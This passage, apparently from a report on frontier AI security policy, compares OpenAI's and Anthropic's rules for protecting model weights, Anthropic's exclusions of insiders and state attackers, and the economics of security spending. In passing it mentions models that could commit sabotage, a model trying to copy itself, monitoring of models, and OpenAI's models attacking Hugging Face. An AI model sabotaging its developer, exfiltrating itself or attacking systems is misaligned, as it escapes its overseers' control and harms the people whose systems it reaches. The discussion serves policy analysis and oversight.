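At the time of the filing, Anthropic was also still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, whereas under a strict conditional rule those implications would already be in the policy.

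### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The consequences for security vary with the type of capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2 of the policy, explains that a High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls, while safeguards against misuse apply only if OpenAI offers the model to outsiders. Only cybersecurity capabilities trigger safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. The commentary also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. A developer that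 hasn't decided what a threshold requires has to decide under pressure when a model reaches it.

OpenAI came close to that position in August 2026, when it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company tightened network access, staff and system permissions, and the confined environments where its models run. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and was preparing another version of its framework.

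OpenAI's second policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, contains risk tiers, a procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and a chapter on security. OpenAI (2026) introduced the document in May 2026 as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements, and wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation.

The table compares the main policies of the two companies, using version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.4 of Anthropic's.

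| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A High or Critical capability in areas such as biology and chemistry or cybersecurity | Help with known weapons, help with new weapons, possible sabotage by a model, or automated research |
| Security response | Controls at High for biology and chemistry; at Critical, safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | ASL-3 protections or better for weapons; at the research threshold, projects to develop much stronger security |
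| Models used only inside the company | Security controls do not depend on release; Critical requires safeguards during development | Regular reports cover the riskiest internal models; planned logs cover all critical development work |
| If rivals are less careful | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Anthropic keeps its own plans but does not promise to follow its industry recommendations alone |

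Neither company promises to reach a particular RAND level. Anthropic uses one only in its recommendations to the industry.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's earlier policies were closer to a strict conditional rule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. These measures were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). AGORA's summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, states that in the October 2024 version, ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop weapons of mass destruction.

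Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required measures in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the new version dropped this commitment and turned some of the measures, including RAND's SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI stressed that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had.

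For each threshold, version 3 has one set of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and another that it thinks every frontier developer should take.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry | Whom the recommendation should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft, and safeguards that users cannot easily get around | Individuals and fairly small teams |
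| Help with new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses; advice to policymakers | Security roughly in line with SL4 | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups |
| Models that could commit serious sabotage | Publish the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Restricted access, code review and monitoring of models | The models themselves |
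| Automated research | Ambitious security research, complete logs of critical work, tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus controls on all insiders | State-backed groups, insiders including the chief executive, and the models themselves |

The gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation is widest in the last row. Anthropic recommends that developers who automate research be able to resist state-backed thieves, but it promises only to explore how to achieve such security, through projects it had launched by April 2026. These projects may fail, and even successful ones won't protect anything until the company puts the results into use. Anthropic writes that it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

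Even the recommendation is weaker than some security specialists want. SL4 is not meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and a model that can speed up AI research is an obvious candidate for such an operation. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft SL5 standard for a developer in almost the same position. Anthropic ties the level to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, so the level can change. It might fall if companies or countries joined such a regime, because they would no longer need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. But SL4 might be too low if the regime excluded a top intelligence service.

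The recommendation on insiders extends to the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. They could misuse a powerful model without stealing it, because internal tools often have fewer restrictions than the public product, and someone with enough access could alter the model. Anthropic therefore recommends rules for internal use, and enough separation and monitoring that even these people can't get around them. This goes well beyond ASL-3, which doesn't cover sophisticated insiders.

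Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI analyse them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Logs make misuse easier to detect and may discourage it, but a chief executive who could order staff to ignore an alarm would be harder to stop than an ordinary employee.

Anthropic said it adopted the new structure partly because it had found lists of controls for future models too rigid. It now prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that its models are safe from particular attackers. It also cited RAND's judgement that companies could not yet stop the most capable states on their own. A company that promised to do so might have to stop work indefinitely.

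An argument is more flexible than a list but harder to check. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Until then, Anthropic judges its own arguments. It also grades itself on the public goals in its safety roadmap, which it does not treat as firm commitments.

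Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay development and deployment as necessary until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk. Both promises depend on knowledge of rivals that Anthropic admits it will often lack. The first may also rarely apply. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes only a few months often separate the leading US companies.

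### Models that never leave the company

Much of the risk arises before a model is released, so a policy that only requires security to be in place by release would miss it. The weights exist as soon as training begins, and a thief could copy them months before customers see the model. The newest models are likely to be the most valuable to a thief, and staff may run versions without the restrictions in the public release.

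A model can also cause harm while only its developer is using it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) linked two events of that summer, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models and the early evidence about Astra, to growing risks from developing and testing models internally. Keeping a model off the market would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's requirement for safeguards during development addresses this risk, but it applies only to models that reach Critical, so researchers could be using a model just below that threshold every day without those safeguards.

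Anthropic relies more on reporting. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its released models. The report also covers any internal models that Anthropic judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports, because of possible sabotage or automated research. At a minimum, it must include internal models that carry out large-scale research entirely on their own. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days from recognising the added risk to publish an analysis. The deadline encourages the company to examine its internal models, but they may already be in use during those 30 days.

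Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and lists model weight security among the ways to block harmful actions by a model. The same protections can therefore guard against both outside thieves and a model that tries to copy itself.

In November 2026, Anthropic applied a security standard even earlier, before training. Mathur reported that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to improve the protection of the model's weights, and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more and denied that an incident had prompted it. Applying the standard before training is the most logical approach, because a dangerous model then never exists without the intended protection. The delay was voluntary, however, and Anthropic could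 choose differently for the model after that.

### Does one company's security matter if its rivals are weak?

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. If a thief can take an equally capable model from a less careful company, strong security at one developer mostly changes whose model the thief steals. If someone has published similar weights, theft isn't necessary. In either case, a company slowed down by its security may lose its lead while doing little for public safety.

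A simplified example shows when the argument works. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models and a thief tries to steal from each. Each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success against ordinary security and a 5 per cent chance against strong security.

| Companies with strong security | Chance that the thief obtains at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% |
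| One | 1 − 0.95 × 0.5² = 76.3% |
| Two | 1 − 0.95² × 0.5 = 54.9% |
| Three | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% |

The first developer to improve its security lowers the chance by about 11 percentage points, and the last lowers it by about 41, although each does the same work at the same cost. If a fourth developer released an equivalent model for anyone to download, the chance would be 100 per cent in every row.

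The example also shows the main objection, which is that each company can look at its two weak rivals, conclude that its own effort would achieve little, and do nothing. All three would be right that acting alone achieves a reduction of only 11 points, but the danger would stay at 87.5 per cent when together they could have reduced it to 14.3. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and gives it as the reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protection, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

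That reasoning is stronger for pauses than for security, because a company can often improve its security without stopping work or giving up its lead. At SL4, improving security is harder to separate from pausing, because preventing leaks takes priority over the organisation's other goals.

The argument also assumes that rival models can substitute for one another, which is least true of the most advanced model until competitors catch up. Amodei has estimated the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months, according to Mathur. The leading developer therefore has the weakest grounds for relying on marginal risk, and also the most to lose commercially by ignoring it.

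Another assumption is that rivals won't respond. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they do. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, one company's security is worth more than the 11 points in the example, because it makes the next company more likely to improve its own. The evidence is his own account, and he acknowledges that competition can also lower standards and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

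Both developers' policies allow marginal reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). One careless release could therefore lead a second company to weaken its safeguards, which could then give a third company a reason to do the same.

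If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution, it must publish an analysis of how its models and protections compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even if its own share is small, and the decision needs higher-level approval than usual if marginal risk plays a major role. These conditions make the reasoning visible, but every company could still reach the same conclusion.

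Companies could solve the problem if each agreed to strengthen its security once the others had done so. Anthropic's promise to match competitors who can contain the risk is a limited version of this, but it requires strong evidence about those competitors' defences. Publishing enough detail to convince rivals could also help attackers.

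## Which attackers did Anthropic leave out of its protection standard, and why?

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is the best-documented case of a developer naming attackers it does not claim to stop. Anthropic first listed them in October 2024, added more in May 2025, and discussed them again in two risk reports in 2026. Its reasons for leaving them out changed over that time.

### The standard of October 2024

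Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for ASL-3 security to hold off non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. It specified many of the measures, such as keeping sensitive weights in central storage. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a standard that defines more exactly which attackers to stop and gives the company more freedom to decide how. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the standard as amended in May 2025. The goal in both the October 2024 and May 2025 versions is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

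The 2024 standard covers politically motivated hackers, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. It also covers states when they use broad, untargeted methods, such as sending the same malicious email to thousands of companies.

Anthropic excluded states that single it out, for example with a newly devised series of attacks or by recruiting an employee. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days. In a footnote, it excluded highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. "Most attackers" therefore means most by number, since the few excluded groups are the most likely to succeed.

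Anthropic's stated reason for leaving these attackers out was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". ASL-3 was meant for models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A state weapons programme already employs specialists, so it would learn little from a stolen copy, while a terrorist group without specialists could gain far more.

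In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop such weapons. A model that reached it would have needed more than ASL-3 protection, so Anthropic could leave states out only while its tests showed that a model was still below the threshold.

The argument doesn't cover what might happen to a stolen copy later. A state that didn't need the model's help with weapons could still pass the weights to an allied militia or have them stolen in turn. The argument also covers only harm from weapons. A state might want the model for cyberattacks or for its own AI research, and tests of weapons knowledge are little guide to how useful it would be for either.

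To meet the standard, Anthropic has to map the likely attacks, follow recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and document how its protections work in other companies' data centres. It expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees for security and related work. Anthropic itself decides whether its protections are good enough, and the standard doesn't require it to pass the audits.

### The change of May 2025

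On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the footnote to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. On its update page, Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave no reason.

| Attacker | October 2024 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | In scope | In scope |
| States using broad, untargeted methods | In scope | In scope |
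| Employees without access to systems that process weights | In scope | In scope |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | In scope, apart from highly sophisticated ones whom a state has compromised | Out of scope |
| Other insiders whom a state has compromised | In scope unless highly sophisticated | Out of scope |
| States that specifically target Anthropic | Out of scope | Out of scope |
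| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Anthropic distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A basic insider has neither standing nor temporary access, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. A researcher who works on those systems every day is therefore sophisticated even if they know nothing about hacking.

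Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights. The number of these employees depends on how many people can request access, even if they rarely do. ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's SL3, which should stop a disgruntled researcher who already works with the model.

The reason Anthropic gave for excluding states does not apply to these employees, because an engineer acting alone has no weapons programme. If the engineer sold the weights to a terrorist group or posted them online, the weights would reach the people ASL-3 is supposed to keep them from.

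Anthropic still guards against its own staff. An employee who needs the weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. An engineer would therefore have to deceive or recruit a colleague to steal the weights. Anthropic had described plans for such controls in October 2024, along with simulated insider attacks. The new footnote did not withdraw those plans, but it meant that Anthropic no longer had to be highly protected against these employees to meet its own standard.

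Later in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic had not determined that the model had reached the threshold for this protection but could not rule it out, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution and kept the option of returning to weaker protection. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried.

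The security part of ASL-3 added more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. About 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the range it had expected to need. A year earlier, it had put the figure at about 8 per cent.

Anthropic was cautious in applying the standard before it had proof that the model was dangerous enough to need it, but it had first made the standard easier to meet. It may have made that change because it concluded that it could not yet claim strong protection against employees with access, or because it wanted to clarify what it had always meant. The update page doesn't support one explanation over the other.

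### Do a cloud company's employees count as insiders?

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude in its data centres, as Amazon and Google already did. The same day, Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

He started from the premise that the standard covers corporate espionage teams and states no exception for the companies that host Claude. Because Claude was available in many cloud regions, he inferred that many ordinary data centres held its weights. A senior executive at a hosting company could order a team to take the weights. The team could alter the access logs or, when a new copy of Claude was being set up, redirect the traffic to a different machine.

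Habryka argued that a competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights, for example by copying the contents of a machine's memory. He cited a paper in which Anthropic had described how data centres could make this much harder. Most of the paper's recommendations were not yet standard practice, and he took this as a sign that Anthropic's own suppliers did not fully follow them.

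Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He guessed there was about a 6 per cent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He did not think Anthropic was especially reckless to use their data centres. His concern was whether Anthropic's written commitments had any force.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at close to zero. He argued that the theft would be a felony and that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka replied with an invented case in which 30 per cent of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best model, and stolen weights raise the chance of having it by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is

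0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3 per cent of the company's value.

If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the expected loss equals this gain when exposure would destroy 30 per cent of the company's value:

0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03.

In this invented case, the theft would be profitable on average if a scandal cost the company less than that. But the calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which could deter an executive even if shareholders would gain. Habryka pointed out that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite huge potential consequences.

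Anthropic promised strong protection against certain groups, whether or not they were likely to attack. A low chance of an attack therefore reduces the risk but doesn't determine whether Anthropic met its standard.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and made no exceptions for cloud companies. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote in an email that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

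Both of Clinton's statements can be true, but they offer different kinds of reassurance. If the cloud companies' executives count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic has kept its commitment, but only because it never claimed to be highly protected against them. If they don't, Anthropic does claim strong protection against them, and it has kept its commitment only if it has that protection.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, at first wrote that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy. He understood insiders to include people at other companies with authorised access, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as closer to his reading. Habryka thought this reading was strained. He estimated that it would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, whereas he and the readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. He wrote that such a reading would let Anthropic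 send unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive, with a promise not to use them, and still comply with its policy.

Karnofsky then explained that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had it. The policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is much broader. He had asked around but was still not sure why Anthropic had worded it this way. He thought that cloud employees who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights were in scope after all. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details.

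Another participant argued that competent cloud companies already prevent their staff from taking customers' data. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that even its most privileged employees cannot read such data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. This is good evidence that a lone technician with physical access to a server could not take the data, but weaker evidence that a team backed by the company's leaders, with enough time to attack the hardware, would also fail. Thiergart and colleagues noted that commercial chipmakers do not claim to protect against physical attack.

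Anthropic also requires its cloud partners to keep audit logs, control access, test their defences and protect against their own insiders. These duties have a similar weakness, because the partner's managers would normally enforce them. They help if an employee acts without the company's knowledge, but much less if a senior executive has ordered the theft.

The exchange showed that Anthropic's policy was unclear about who counted as an insider. Habryka was about 75 per cent confident that a neutral third party would agree with his reading. The exchange did not establish whether the weights were safe. Habryka relied on public information about where Claude was available and on the general difficulty of protecting hardware, and he did not demonstrate a breach or an attack on the machines that run Claude. In Anthropic's replies, Clinton could not give details and Karnofsky did not know all of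 them.

The word "most" is also ambiguous. Anthropic could say it was highly protected against most corporate espionage teams even if three of the world's largest companies could get past its defenses. That would fit the wording but exempt the companies with the easiest access to the machines.

The insider exclusion may also weaken Anthropic's protection against outsiders. One participant objected that criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If the exclusion applied to a large share of technical staff, it would be hard to see how Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime.

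A criminal with a stolen password faces obstacles that the employee does not, such as needing a physical security key and an approved laptop. But malicious software could wait until the employee had logged in and then act from that laptop. The security team would see much the same activity whether the employee was a thief or a victim, so it would need many of the same defences in both cases.

### From "not needed" to "not yet achieved"

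Karnofsky also argued for leaving out people with authorised access, saying that extra security against them would bring limited benefits because Anthropic already had its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. He thought the main danger from models at this level came from individuals and small terrorist groups. He therefore thought Anthropic needed security that kept out most opportunistic attackers, and that theft by a large technology company would not add much to the risk.

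These are versions of Anthropic's original argument that it did not need to stop the excluded attackers. The point about terrorists is reasonable for a cloud company that wants to study a competitor's model and keep it secret, but less so for an employee who might leak the weights to anyone. A company's self-interest also provides only partial protection, because it reflects what the company would lose and not the harm to everyone else.

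In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave a different reason, writing that defence against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers required investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". By then it had dropped the detailed criteria for ASL-3 but kept the name for its stronger set of protections, with the same exclusions. The report also kept the definition based on access to systems that process weights, although Karnofsky had said he would press for a clearer policy.

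Anthropic still made its earlier argument. Elsewhere in the report, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model, could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new chemical or biological weapons, though it acknowledged substantial uncertainty. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore say without contradiction that it lacked these defences and did not yet need them, at least against the risk from such weapons.

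The August 2026 risk report put more weight on what developers could achieve, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By the blogger's account, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop the excluded attackers, and gave three reasons why the task was getting harder:

- Anthropic was adding computing capacity from providers whose security varied in maturity, which gave attackers more places to try.
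- Models were improving faster than defences, so motivated attackers were becoming more capable.
- Anthropic was closing off other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as collecting its answers to train another model, which made theft of the weights more attractive.

The concern about providers is relevant to the dispute over cloud companies because it suggests that Clinton's assurance about equal protection was harder to fulfil in some data centres than in others. It doesn't show that a corporate espionage team could take the weights.

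The blogger also noted that Anthropic's policy had no separate threshold for offensive cyber capability. Yet tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered by invitation only, had found a major advance in that capability. A state that had nothing to learn about weapons from such a model might still want to use it to break into computers. The tests of weapons knowledge that supported the exclusion in 2024 could not rule out that benefit.

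The shift from "not needed" to "not yet achieved" matters because only the first reason can become false as models grow more capable. The argument that states would gain little from a model would no longer hold if the model were capable enough. Under the policy of May 2025, a model that substantially helped state weapons programmes would also have required stronger protection. But however dangerous a model becomes, Anthropic can still truthfully say that its defences are not good enough. Saying so acknowledges a gap in its security but does not limit the resulting risk.

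The earlier argument is weakest for a model that could speed up AI development, because a state would have much to gain from stealing it. Anthropic itself recommends that developers of models that automate AI research be able to stop state-backed groups and insiders. Under the standard Quinn and colleagues recommend to companies, Anthropic accepts the risk from these attackers until it has such protection in place.

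Anthropic's point that no developer can stop these attackers is more convincing for states than for insiders. RAND agreed about the most capable states, but its SL3 covers insiders, and RAND estimated that a company could put it in place in six to twelve months. Anthropic had excluded employees with access for 15 months when the August 2026 report appeared, although RAND published its detailed list of controls only that month. If RAND's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic excluded these employees less because of technical limits than because of how much cost and disruption it was prepared to accept.

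## How much is protection worth to a developer?

A developer that could stop more attackers but thinks the cost too high is comparing the price of protection with the loss it would prevent. The usual starting point is expected annual loss, which is the chance of an incident in a year multiplied by the damage. If a developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights this year, and the theft would cost it $1 billion, its expected loss is

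0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million.

Suppose that physical login tokens and tighter access rules cost $20 million a year and cut the chance to 6 per cent. The expected loss falls by $40 million, so the developer comes out $20 million ahead. If spending another $20 million would only cut the chance from 6 to 5 per cent, the expected loss would fall by just $10 million. On financial grounds alone, the developer should buy the first set of controls and accept the remaining risk.

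The damage from stolen weights is hard to estimate. The developer loses customers or some of its lead over competitors, but not what it spent on training, because it still has its own copy. In its study of algorithmic insights, RAND warned that leaks could wipe out advantages that had taken years and billions of dollars to build. It left each organisation to decide which insights were worth protecting.

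### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, developed a widely cited model of how much a company should spend. It covers a single period and uses four quantities:

- v is the vulnerability, or the chance that an attack succeeds if the company adds no security.
- L is the potential loss, which is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks.
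- z is the additional spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the chance that an attack still succeeds after that spending.

The examples below assume that someone is certain to attack, so L is the damage. Gordon and Loeb also assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no finite amount of money removes the risk completely.

Spending z lowers the expected loss from vL to S(z, v) × L, so the company's net benefit is

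(v − S(z, v)) × L − z.

The best amount, z*, is where this stops rising. The first term, vL, doesn't depend on z. If S′ is the change in S from one more dollar (a negative number, because spending lowers the risk), the net benefit stops rising when

−S′(z*) × L = 1.

The company should keep spending on protection until an extra dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. If even the first dollar reduces it by less than that, the company should spend nothing.

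To get further, Gordon and Loeb had to choose a formula for S. They tried two families:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1),

where α and β describe how well the spending works. For both families, they proved that the best amount never exceeds vL/e, where e is about 2.718. This is about 37 per cent of the expected loss.

The second family shows where the limit comes from. For a given vulnerability, it can be rewritten as S = v × e^(−kz), which means that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The condition for the best amount then gives

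z* = ln(kvL) / k.

Dividing by the expected loss vL and writing x for kvL gives ln(x)/x. Its maximum is 1/e, at x = e.

For the developer with a 10 per cent vulnerability and a possible loss of $1 billion, the ceiling is

0.10 × $1 billion / 2.718 ≈ $37 million.

The developer should spend that much only if each halving of the risk costs about $25.5 million. At that price, the spending lowers the chance of theft to 3.7 per cent. If security is cheaper, the developer can become safer for less money. It should also spend less if security is much more expensive, because it would get too little protection for its money.

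The formula also affects which assets are worth spending on. In the second family, the most vulnerable information may not be worth protecting, because a modest budget barely reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell a division, which so many people know about that keeping it secret would cost too much. A training method that hundreds of researchers understand may also cost too much to keep secret.

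A company can apply the model without knowing the whole curve. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) suggests that managers estimate the value and vulnerability of each set of information, then ask whether spending another $1 million would save more than $1 million. In its invented example, a household appliance maker spends $4 million to protect a $100 million database with a 60 per cent chance of a breach. It spends only $3 million on a database of the same value with an 80 per cent chance, because the paper assumes that the first few million dollars reduce the second database's risk faster.

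A developer that assesses its assets one at a time can undervalue controls that protect several of them. If a $50 million login system reduces expected losses by $30 million on the weights and another $30 million on research code, neither reduction alone justifies the cost, but the $60 million total does. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that they had not modelled such shared investments.

### Harm to outsiders

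The developer's $1 billion loss leaves out anyone else whom a thief might harm with the model. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality. Suppose that it comes to $20 billion. The total loss is then $21 billion, and the ceiling becomes

0.10 × $21 billion / 2.718 ≈ $773 million.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later extension of the model, in which the 37 per cent limit applies to the combined losses of the company and everyone else.

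The ceiling rises 21-fold, but the best amount to spend usually rises by less. The table shows that amount under the second family of formulas, with the remaining chance of theft in brackets.

| Cost of each halving of the risk | Counting only the developer's $1 billion | Counting all $21 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $19 million (0.7%) | $41 million (0.03%) |
| $25.5 million | $37 million (3.7%) | $149 million (0.2%) |
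| $50 million | $24 million (7.2%) | $243 million (0.3%) |
| $70 million | Nothing (10%) | $306 million (0.5%) |

The gap between the columns is widest when security is expensive. In the last row, a developer that considers only its own losses should spend nothing, although spending $306 million would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Its managers could therefore leave the public at far too much risk even if their calculations were correct.

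Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to look for it. Competition with less careful rivals adds to the problem.

One way governments can close the gap is to require particular protections by law, whether or not the company judges them worthwhile. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying that AI developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

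The other main approach is liability. If courts make a developer pay for harm done with a stolen model, its own loss moves closer to $21 billion, and it can decide how to reduce the risk. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* examines legal cases to estimate how much harm security breaches do to others and how much of that harm the legal system makes companies pay for. Liability has weaknesses in the case of stolen weights, because victims might never learn which model an attacker used, and a company cannot pay out more than it and its insurers have.

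Public funding is a third possibility. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security. Joint investment by governments and AI developers, in measures that no single company could afford or justify commercially, ranked sixth for importance. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which tests and audits AI developers' security, and they disclosed that the company could profit from the recommendations. That is a reason for caution about the ranking, but the argument for public funding follows from the externality.

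Some of a developer's security spending may only send thieves to a less careful rival, which is the marginal-risk argument again. If so, the public benefit is smaller than in the table, and a rule for the whole industry makes more sense than pressure on one company.

### Controls that work only together

The 37 per cent limit depends on the shape of S. The mathematicians Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that it holds whenever S is "log-convex", according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022). Log-convex roughly means that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

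Security doesn't have to work that way. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered threats that a company can eliminate completely by spending some fixed amount, b. His formula is

S = v × (1 − z/b)^k for spending below b, and zero above it.

With this formula, the last dollars remove a growing share of the remaining risk. Willemson showed that, with a small adjustment to the formula, the best amount to spend could approach 50 per cent of the expected loss without breaking Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions. When he relaxed one technical condition, the best amount could approach 100 per cent. For example, if $95 million would eliminate an expected loss of $100 million at a steady rate, the company should spend all $95 million.

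The original model may fit the protection of model weights even less well, since one forgotten outside connection can undo the isolation of a whole network. Suppose that a package of controls costs $60 million and cuts the chance of theft from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but only if the developer installs all of it. The full package reduces the expected loss by $90 million, so it is clearly worth buying. A manager who treated $37 million as a limit would either reject it or buy part of it and get almost no protection.

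Gordon and Loeb stated that they assumed companies could buy security in small amounts and had no new fixed costs. The highest security levels can involve large fixed costs, such as a shielded building or a custom chip, so the 37 per cent figure is least reliable for them.

### An attacker who keeps trying

Gordon and Loeb also assumed that a company's spending on security doesn't change how often anyone attacks it. This may be reasonable for criminals who don't single out a target, but a state that wants a particular model can respond to better defences by trying harder.

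Ebel and Mitra added an attacker who chooses how many attempts to make. If each attempt has an independent chance s of success, the chance that at least one of y attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^y.

The attacker gains G from a success, pays c for each attempt, and picks the y that maximizes expected profit. The developer moves first, knowing that the attacker will respond this way. Ebel and Mitra found that, in general, the developer should then spend substantially more than the original model suggests.

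An invented example shows why. Suppose that the weights are worth $1 billion to the attacker and each attempt costs $10 million.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts the attacker makes | Chance of losing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 91% |
| 5% | 32 | 81% |
| 2% | 35 | 51% |
| Just under 1% | 0 | 0% |

Halving the chance per attempt from 10 to 5 per cent achieves little, because the attacker makes ten more attempts. But once the chance falls below

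1 − e^(−c/G) = 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 1 per cent,

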